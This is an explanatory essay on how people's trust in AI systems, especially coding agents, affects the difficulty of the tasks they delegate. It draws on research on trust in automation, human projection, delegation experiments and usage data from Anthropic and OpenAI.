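# How trust in an AI system shapes the difficulty of the tasks people give it

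## Trust, delegation and the difficulty of a task

People give an AI system the work they believe it can do, so its success rate depends partly on how capable its users already thought it was. Suppose a software team uses two coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a code base, edit it and run tests. The team gives the first agent routine fixes, such as correcting a mislabelled button or updating an old library. It trusts the second agent more, so it gives that agent the hardest bugs, such as a fault that appears only when two customers pay at the same moment. Each agent finishes about 70% of its tasks, even though the second agent's tasks are harder.

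A manager who sees only the two figures would probably be wrong to decide that the agents are equally good and keep the cheaper one. The second agent reached 70% on harder work and would most likely have done better on the routine fixes, while nobody knows how the first would have handled the payment fault. But this conclusion depends on details the figures leave out. The team may have written far better instructions for the hard bugs, an engineer may have corrected the second agent every few minutes, or the team may be wrong about which bugs are hard.

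Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that an average score doesn't measure capability on its own, because it depends on the test as well as the system. In the software team, users rather than a test designer determine the *task mix*, the distribution of tasks by kind and difficulty that each system receives, and they base it largely on trust. Two systems of very different ability can therefore have the same success rate.

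### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines long predates language models and developed through studies of autopilots, factory controllers and navigation systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller fully and still work by hand because switching it on takes too long.

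Another tradition defines trust by willingness. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See call the most widely used definition. Both belief and willingness affect which tasks people give an AI system, so *trust* here means a person's belief about how likely the system is to succeed at a task, together with the willingness to act on that belief. People who share the same belief can differ in willingness. For example, a bank and a hobbyist may both expect an agent to fix nine bugs in ten, but only the hobbyist lets it work on the payment code.

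*Reliance* is what a person does with the system, such as handing it a task or accepting its answer unchecked. *Delegation* is the kind of reliance in which a person hands the system a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegating transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work.

Researchers often infer trust from reliance because logs record only reliance. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to this practice in software engineering research, where many articles treat a high rate of accepted code suggestions as trust. Developers also accept code because a deadline is close or because little depends on it, and many who doubt an assistant's accuracy use it anyway. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes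 that reliance without trust is an established idea in the wider literature too. If the team's log shows every hard bug going to the second agent, that is evidence of reliance but not necessarily of trust, since the first agent may have been out of service that month.

*Trustworthiness* is how capable the system is at a given task, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches that capability, *overtrust* when it exceeds it, and *distrust* when it falls short. They also define two terms that are relevant to how people sort tasks. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A team whose trust has low resolution would treat a strong agent and a weak one much alike. *Functional specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system. An engineer who trusts an agent to write tests but distrusts it with database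 changes shows high functional specificity.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, provide the corresponding terms for behaviour. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, and *disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See's cases include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Overtrust and misuse usually occur together, but a team can overrate an agent's ability at some job for years and never misuse it if the job never comes up.

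Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. In a related situation, a manager might order engineers to give every bug to the agent. The mix of tasks in the usage records would then reflect that order and have little to do with the engineers' trust.

### What makes a task difficult

*Task difficulty* means how hard a task is by a measure that does not depend on the AI's result, usually the time a skilled person would need. If the team instead called a bug hard whenever an agent failed on it, every bug an agent fixed would count as easy, and the team could not tell if one agent had done as well as another on harder bugs. An upgrade that let the agent fix more bugs would also seem to have made the bugs easier.

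Statistical methods that estimate difficulty from results have a subtler form of this problem. Item response theory, a technique from psychological testing, gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, choosing the values that best fit the answers. It works well when many candidates take the same test, but the team's two agents worked on entirely separate sets of bugs. Raising the second agent's ability and the difficulty of all its bugs by the same amount would leave the predicted results unchanged, so the results alone cannot show which values are right. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), even with shared questions the estimated difficulties may change too often to be useful, because the population of AI systems is small and always in flux.

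METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, takes difficulty from people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt software and research tasks and rated most tasks by the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. At the short end is a task of a few seconds: picking out which of four files is a shell script. Working out the rules for converting data from one format to another, and writing the program, takes about an hour. Rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on a graphics processor takes a working day. They then fit a curve to each AI agent's results:

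p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's *time horizon*. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Readers confuse the two often enough that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses the difference first in its list of frequently asked questions.

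The time people take on a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. It depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave people METR's own bug reports, outside contractors needed far longer than the engineers who maintained the code. A long total time can also reflect the volume of work rather than its difficulty, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The most awkward defect is that different things are hard for people and for language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares difficulty scores based on models' answers with several human-based measures, and most of the correlations are weak. Two sets of bugs could therefore take skilled people the same number of hours, yet one could be much harder for an agent.

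Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty in more detail, rating each task from 0 upwards on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. They use written rubrics that don't depend on how any AI system performed. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. These ratings show more about why a task is hard than a number of hours does, but an ordinary team with a list of bugs can probably still only get an estimate in hours of skilled work.

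### The instruction and the checking

*Specification* is how fully an instruction states the goal, the constraints and what counts as done. *Supervision* is checking, approving, interrupting or correcting what the system does. Tomašev and colleagues list a task's complexity separately from how detailed the request is, how much freedom the delegate has and how closely it is monitored.

For example, an engineer who wants the payment fault fixed can write "checkout is broken, please fix it", or can attach the error log, name the two functions involved, forbid changes to the database and supply a test that the repaired code must pass. With either message, the engineer can approve every edit or leave the agent to work until the end of the day. These choices change the agent's chance of success, even though the bug is the same. They also change what a success means. If the engineer notices a mistake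 and corrects the agent, the task may still be logged as completed, but part of the credit belongs to the engineer.

A task's difficulty is hard to separate from how well it is specified, because a skilled person also works more slowly from a vague request. The remedy is to settle the wording before timing anyone. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions as the AI agents, and it designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The times it records for those experts therefore measure difficulty when a task is well specified. Much real work also depends on context missing from the instructions, such as earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

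Trust can affect all three at once. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes *assistive* trust, where the human remains the main decision-maker, from *delegated* trust, where the agent is responsible for changing code or running tools. Someone who moves from assistive to delegated trust may give the agent harder tasks, or the same tasks with less explanation and fewer checks. They may also give it tasks that are riskier but no harder. Deleting a customer database, for example, takes one command and almost no skilled time, but few people would let an agent do it unsupervised. Tomašev and colleagues are surely right that irreversible actions call for stricter control.

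### Benchmarks, usage records and experiments

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts under the same conditions. Its main advantage is that users' trust cannot affect which tasks a system receives. However, the benchmark's developers still choose the tasks. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) says that developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, and acknowledges that this could bias the selection.

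*Deployment data* come from real use, where users chose the tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes analyses of such data as the Economic Index. There are too many conversations for people to read, so the company uses a *model judge*, a language model that rates transcripts for difficulty, success or other features. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude reads anonymised transcripts and estimates how long a person would have needed without AI, how independently the system worked and whether it succeeded. This can bring the circularity back, because a judge that sees an agent fail forty times may rate the task as harder for that reason.

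Deployment data are subject to two kinds of error that a benchmark with fixed tasks largely avoids. *Confounding* is a misleading association between two things that arises because a third influences both. In the software team, a bug's difficulty influences both which agent gets it and whether the agent fixes it, so comparing the two success rates mixes the agents' ability with the bugs' difficulty. A *selection effect* is an error that arises because the observed cases were chosen for reasons related to the result. The engineers probably kept some bugs for themselves because they thought no agent could fix them. Those bugs are missing from both records, so both agents look better than they would on the whole backlog.

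A *randomised experiment* avoids the first error by assigning tasks at random. If the team tossed a coin to assign each bug, the agents would, over enough bugs, get a similar mix of hard and easy ones, and a lasting gap in success would have to come from the agents or from how people treated them. Random assignment doesn't account for the bugs that the engineers never put in the pool.

### From past experience to new belief

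The terms form a loop. Past experience with a system shapes a person's belief about what it can do. That belief influences which tasks they give it, how fully they explain those tasks and how closely they check the work. The recorded result depends on the task, the instructions, the checking and the system's ability, and it becomes part of the experience that shapes the next belief.

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as such a closed loop. People learn what a machine can do mostly by relying on it, so people who don't trust a system get little of the experience that could build trust. A small difference in first impressions can therefore lead one operator to automate fully and another not to automate at all. Other factors affect every step of the loop. Reputation and gossip shape people's beliefs about a machine before they use it, and people weigh their trust in it against their confidence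 in doing the job by hand. Products also change while people are learning to use them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came to work for longer stretches without stopping, and the company suggested that this may reflect a combination of growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

The last link, from result back to belief, can mislead users. Suppose the team moves its second agent to still harder bugs and the success rate drops. An engineer who watches only the rate will trust the agent less and give it easier work next quarter, although its ability hasn't changed. If the engineer has also stopped checking the agent's work closely, they can instead come to trust it too much. Lee and See observe that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust keeps growing even when occasional faults occur.

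## How people judge what an AI can do and decide what to hand over

Most people judge a coding agent by what it fails at as well as how often it fails. If it can't correct a mislabelled button, they will probably doubt that it can do anything else, but they may forgive it for missing a payment fault that the whole team also missed. Making this allowance is sensible as long as the person knows which tasks are hard for the agent, but most users only know which tasks are hard for people.

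### Human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses the term *human projection* for the habit of predicting an AI's performance from what people find difficult. In its model, people assume that an agent, human or machine, has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics and succeeds more often on easier tasks. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 10%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, because the strong student is five times as likely to solve a hard problem, while both students solve at least 90% of the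 easy ones.

This reasoning works well for students. The trouble comes from the second part of the model, in which people apply the human scale of difficulty to a machine:

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, where a person judges the AI entirely by what is hard for it, to 1, where they judge it entirely by what is hard for people.

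To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. They then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results accurately. On average, the participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 participants predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, and their expectations fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

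Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved another problem, and revised one of their predictions. A success raised their expectations more when the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when the problem was easy for people. Each extra ten points of human difficulty increased the rise after a success by about 1.6 percentage points, but reduced the drop after a failure by only about 0.8 points.

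Projection also affects which tasks people delegate. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on using an AI for only one of two kinds of task, even where that would be best. If they see the AI beat people at one kind, they infer that it has more ability than people and expect it to win at the other kind too. If they don't use it at all, they see nothing that could change a low opinion of it. In their model, as the technology improves, people adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

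A second experiment tested the all-or-nothing prediction with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, saw the result of each choice, and then decided who would handle each set. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and the other with an anonymous "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. These figures come from only 117 people. In a larger first sample, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI both sets, but no more likely to choose the best policy. The researchers attribute this lack of improvement to participants misjudging which set was harder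 for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether the same habit affects how people react to a real product, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw more human-like errors, which were close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. The other group saw answers that were further off, though other parents had rated them equally useless. The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, and 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second.

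How hard a task is for people can help predict how hard it will be for an AI. On METR's software tasks, agents failed more often as the time people needed went up, so an engineer who expects an agent to struggle with a day-long job is broadly right. Human difficulty is a poorer guide for choosing between two bugs that would take a person equally long.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If projection governs reliance as well as belief, people should use an AI less after it fails at something easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written descriptions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay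 to use the tool on a new diagram, given that they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing failures on hard ones.

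This null result is weaker evidence against projection than it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that a failure on a very easy problem lowers expectations by about five percentage points more than a failure on a very hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that would be worth two or three cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about five cents, so it could easily have missed one that small. They did find that easy errors lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be, measured by questionnaire, more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors also lowered bids significantly more than five hard ones.

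Bids varied only modestly with the tool's error rate. A participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about the average payout, would have bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten and 25 cents after seeing five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own wording may have lowered the bids.

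### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Nobody can try a general-purpose system on everything, so people guess what it can do from the few tasks they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first, but people did connect subjects that seemed related. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change their view of how the model would do on metabolism. People also changed their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

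Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how people's guesses about a model's abilities can make a better model look worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may reasonably assume that it can also solve single-variable ones, and so give it problems that it gets wrong. The first model makes no mistakes because users give it only arithmetic.

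They looked for this effect in eight real models, combining each model's answers with predictions of what people would believe after seeing one of them. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best for a user who needs to be only 50% confident before using a model. It scored worst for a user who needs 99% confidence, because one good answer led people to expect too much of it. The margin was tiny, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those models are now far out of date, and real users see more than one answer. But the invented example requires only that a system's strengths differ from what people expect, which can be true of a very capable system.

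People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over between jobs that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Each job lasted ten rounds, in an order that varied between participants. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one job started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

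Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between jobs as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three jobs and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Participants' slow learning within a job is harder to justify. The researchers used each participant's answers to hypothetical questions to estimate how far a single result should have moved that person's belief. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far. If engineers learn this slowly, they will for some time keep giving an upgraded agent the work that suited the old one.

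People might learn even more slowly outside the laboratory. Participants in this experiment saw the assistant's answer in every round, even when they had answered themselves, whereas people at work mostly see results only for the tasks they hand over.

A few confident errors can lower people's trust in a system long after it improves. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which participants bet up to 10 cents a round on whether a simulated question-answering system was right. Five wrong answers given with high confidence, early in a run of 60, reduced the average bet from about 7 cents to 5, and bets stayed low through the 45 well-calibrated answers that followed. A team could therefore distrust an agent because of one bad week, even if its record since then has been good.

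### The delegation rule

Once people have a belief about what an AI can do, they can use a simple rule to decide what to hand over. The rule is to delegate a task when the expected gain outweighs the time spent explaining it, the effort of checking the result and the expected harm from failure.

Suppose a hard bug would take an engineer eight hours to fix. Briefing the agent and checking its fix takes an hour, and undoing a bad fix takes another. If the engineer gives the agent a 10% chance of success, delegating saves an expected 48 minutes of work but takes nearly two hours, so the engineer should fix the bug by hand. At a 50% chance, delegating saves an expected four hours and takes an hour and a half, so it is worth doing. A wrong label that takes five minutes to fix isn't worth delegating at any level of trust if the briefing and check take six. An engineer who delegates only when the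 expected saving exceeds the expected time spent will therefore hand over harder tasks as trust grows, but keep the most trivial ones.

Experiments support the part of the rule that links belief to delegation. In each round of Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the assistant answer. Their odds of delegating were about a fifth higher when they believed the assistant was 10 points more accurate, and about 14% lower when they were 10 points more confident in their own ability. The rule predicts the effect of confidence, because people have less to gain from delegating a task they can do well themselves.

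However, people often get the inputs to the rule wrong, starting with their own ability. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) studied this with image classification, in which participants choose one of ten labels for a picture. The 902 participants in their two main studies could classify each picture themselves or pass it to an AI that was better than people on average. The researchers propose a simpler rule for this setting, which is that people should do the job if they are certain of the answer and delegate it if they aren't. This works because the task involves no checking, and delegating a picture they would get wrong anyway can't make the result worse.

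When the AI applied such a rule and passed the pictures it was unsure of to people, the pair did better than the AI alone, but they did not when people did the delegating. Fügener and colleagues rule out dislike of the AI as the reason, since participants seemed to welcome its help. Even after participants were taught the rule and followed it conscientiously, their results improved only slightly, because they were sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones. The researchers call the missing skill *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what one knows. Software engineers may have more of it in their own field than people labelling dog breeds, though the researchers cite work suggesting that training adds little and that experts can even have less.

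People also misjudge how much they gain by using AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Each task had an easier and a harder version. In the first study, participants who were free to use a chatbot did so on 38% of the easier versions and 57% of the harder ones. A separate group, asked only what they would prefer, predicted 20% and 46%.

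In the second study, participants predicted that AI would save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easier versions, it made them about 10 seconds slower, so by the delegation rule, people concerned only with time should have done those by hand. Writing the request took longer than reading the answer, even though many participants pasted in the instructions.

Whether AI saved mental effort is less clear, because the studies disagree. In the first study, people who used the chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. In the second, they reported clearly less (1.74 on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for people working alone). The results probably differ because participants in the first study chose when to use AI, and turned to it when they found a task tiring. In the second study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to use it or not.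 The second result is therefore more reliable, and it suggests that AI did save effort on these tasks, although less than people expected. Some participants may have been willing to spend a few extra seconds to save that effort.

In the third study, some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI on later tasks, which were all easy. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Experience with AI therefore made people rely on it more without teaching them when it helped. The increase may simply be inertia, since participants made their choices immediately after the required tasks.

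Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked about 1,000 people how much of a task they would want an AI to do. The 100 tasks included cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any of the tasks, and they usually wanted to lead while the AI assisted. Of the four factors in the survey (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), trust was the most strongly correlated with willingness to delegate. The important parts of trust were belief in the AI's ability and belief that it would protect the person's interests.

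In Lubars and Tan's survey, people tended to be less willing to delegate harder tasks. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that people used AI more on the harder versions, but the two studies measure different things. The negative correlation in the survey came mainly from tasks that need social skills or creativity. Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, the effort or expertise it required had no significant correlation with willingness to delegate. A five-sentence product review is harder than a one-sentence one mainly because it is longer, and length gives people a reason to seek help. The survey also predates modern chatbots and recorded what people said they would want, which poorly predicted what people did in Yu and colleagues' first study.

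### Whether more trust brings harder tasks

These experiments show that people's experiences with an AI change their beliefs about it and that people who believe in it more delegate more, but not that people who come to trust an AI more go on to give it harder tasks. Showing that would take an experiment that changes trust at random and then records the difficulty of the tasks people hand over. Such experiments appear to be rare, perhaps because researchers usually choose the tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that most earlier work studied people who took advice from an AI on tasks that researchers had selected. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, adds that most trust research concerns systems that recommend or inform rather than act.

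Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison of an AI presented as "Morgan" with one presented as a black box comes closest to testing how trust affects task difficulty. Participants initially expected less of the black box and delegated fewer practice problems to it. In the final decision, though, nearly nine in ten people in each group gave the AI the hard problems. The groups differed mainly over the easy problems, which more people gave to Morgan, so the more trusted AI received an easier mix of work. This is only one small experiment, the AI had a large advantage on the hard problems, and the presentation was meant to change projection as well as trust. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more trust always leads people to delegate harder tasks, since people who already give an AI their hardest work can only add easier work.

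Anthis and colleagues' experiment has most of what is needed to test directly whether trust matters more for harder tasks. They varied the tool's record at random, and participants then bid on eight new diagrams, two easier, four of middling difficulty and two harder. If trust does matter more for harder tasks, a bad record should have reduced bids on the harder diagrams more than on the easier ones. The published analysis averages over all eight diagrams, but the data are public, so someone could check.

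*Choosing Challenge* (Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song, 2025), a trial registered in October 2025, directly measures the difficulty of the tasks people choose. Participants choose between a basic task and a longer or more challenging one, both with and without access to an AI chatbot. The researchers plan to recruit 100 MBA students and roughly 800 to 1,100 laboratory participants, and to run the trial until the end of 2026. The registry entry gives no results. The trial varies access to AI, and for some participants adds a message meant to remove the stigma of using it, but it doesn't vary how capable people believe the chatbot to be. It could therefore show whether access to AI leads people to choose harder tasks for themselves, but not whether they hand harder tasks to a system because they trust it more.

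## Whether experienced users give AI harder work

Usage records show that people gave coding agents harder tasks over 2025 and 2026. Some users say they did so because they trusted the agents more, but the agents also improved during that time, new features made it easier to hand over large jobs, and the mix of users changed.

### Harder tasks for coding agents

The most direct accounts of growing trust come from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they began by giving Claude simple tasks and handed over more complex ones over time. One engineer compared this with learning to use Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and finally for the daily commute. Similarly, this engineer at first let Claude write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not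 Python, which they did. That is a move from unfamiliar to familiar work, which isn't necessarily harder.

Staff also chose tasks for reasons other than difficulty. They handed over work that was boring, easy to check or unimportant, and one didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, much as the delegation rule predicts. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The interviews may overstate staff enthusiasm, since Anthropic spoke to the first 53 people who responded, and they were talking to their employer about its own product.

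Anthropic also analysed 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, rating each task's complexity from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (expert work lasting weeks or months). The average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. Tasks averaging 3.2 included finding out why a Python program couldn't load a module, while those averaging 3.8 included building and tuning a cache, which stores results for reuse. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share that involved design or planning from 1% to 10%, even though design was the work staff most often said they kept for themselves.

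The ratings show that the mix of tasks became harder, but not by how much, because the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Not all the work that staff gave Claude was hard. In August, 8.6% of tasks fixed "papercuts", minor annoyances that people would normally put off. As staff relied on Claude more, they probably gave it some easy work too, just as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants handed easy problems to "Morgan".

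Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider group, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The average estimate rose by 27% over the period, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The shift in kinds of work can't explain the whole increase in value, because the estimates also rose within each of the main kinds, by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

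A freelance price is only a rough guide to difficulty because, like the time a task takes, it reflects the amount of work as well as the skill required. The price per session also depends on how users divide their work. An engineer might once have diagnosed the payment fault in one session and repaired it in another. Doing both in one session raises the price per session, although the work is the same. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person taking part. If users automated their routine jobs, the average price of the remaining sessions would rise even if nobody had taken on harder work. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks.

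Figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come closest to measuring difficulty by the time a skilled person would need. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sampled a random 0.1% of the individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. They had the language model GPT-5 mini estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, about a twelvefold increase. The paper's headline figure of "nearly tenfold" is for growth since the start of 2026.

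These shares reflect each user's longest request of the month, so they would rise if people simply used Codex more. Suppose every user sends n requests a month, each with the same chance q of needing at least eight hours:

share of users with at least one such request = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q stayed the same, n would have to grow about 14-fold to raise the share from 2.1% to 25.6%. The same calculation for one-hour requests gives less than a threefold increase. No single increase in the number of requests fits both figures, so people probably shifted towards longer tasks. This is only a rough check, because users differ greatly in how many requests they send.

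Johnston and colleagues tested their time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. GPT-5 mini's estimates can therefore separate easy puzzles from hard ones, but a self-contained puzzle is very different from a day's work in a large code base. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the time thresholds as "directional rather than exact" and notes that the model judge had access to Codex transcripts. The estimates could therefore have risen partly because Codex came to do more in response to similar requests.

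### What longer-standing users bring

The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares people who signed up at different times, using conversations from one week in February 2026. For each additional year since a user had signed up, their prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The tasks whose users had been signed up longest included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users more often asked for haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

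All these conversations took place in the same week, so improvements in the models can't explain the differences. The measure is weak, though. The question "Why did we charge some customers twice?" takes little schooling to read, but an engineer might need several days to find the answer.

The March edition also shows that people use Opus, the most capable and most expensive of Claude's three model classes, more often for work in higher-paid occupations. Anthropic matched each conversation to an occupation and looked up what US workers in that occupation earn. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 of hourly wage. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, it rose by 2.8 points.

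One would expect this pattern if people saved their hardest work for the system they trusted most, as the software team in the opening example did with its second agent. But it could also arise without anyone sorting tasks by difficulty. Programmers might use Opus for everything because their employers pay for it, while students use Sonnet, the default, to stay within their usage limits. Records of one person choosing Opus for some tasks and Sonnet for others would help distinguish these explanations. Wages also don't measure differences in difficulty within an occupation, so a lawyer's routine letter and hardest brief would count as equally valuable if both were matched to the same occupation.

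The average task on Claude.ai became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026. The schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes, and the average hourly wage for the work fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of the total. Anthropic links these changes to more casual users joining and to programmers moving their coding to Claude Code, which it counts as API traffic.

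The average difficulty of prompts can fall even while existing users give Claude harder work. Suppose 100 established users raise the schooling level of their prompts from 12 years to 12.5, and 100 newcomers arrive with prompts at 11 years. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, the average falls from 12 to 11.75. The average on Claude.ai can also fall because programmers take difficult jobs to Claude Code instead, even if their opinion of Claude hasn't changed.

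### Expectations and automated use

For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions to compare what people believe about AI with the work they give it. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, both now and in twelve months. Anthropic also calculated how much of each person's use was automated, meaning they asked Claude to complete a task with little or no input from them.

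People who used Claude in a more automated way thought AI could do more of their work, and expected the same to be true a year later. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over whole tasks may see for themselves what AI can do, or that people who already believe in AI may be more willing to hand tasks over. Both could be true, in which case belief and reliance would reinforce each other. A survey taken once can't show whether the belief or the behaviour came first.

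The survey also does not show that people with higher expectations hand over harder tasks, because someone could automate only simple translations and still have a high automation share. The respondents are an unusual group, too. Only 12% were women, about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied.

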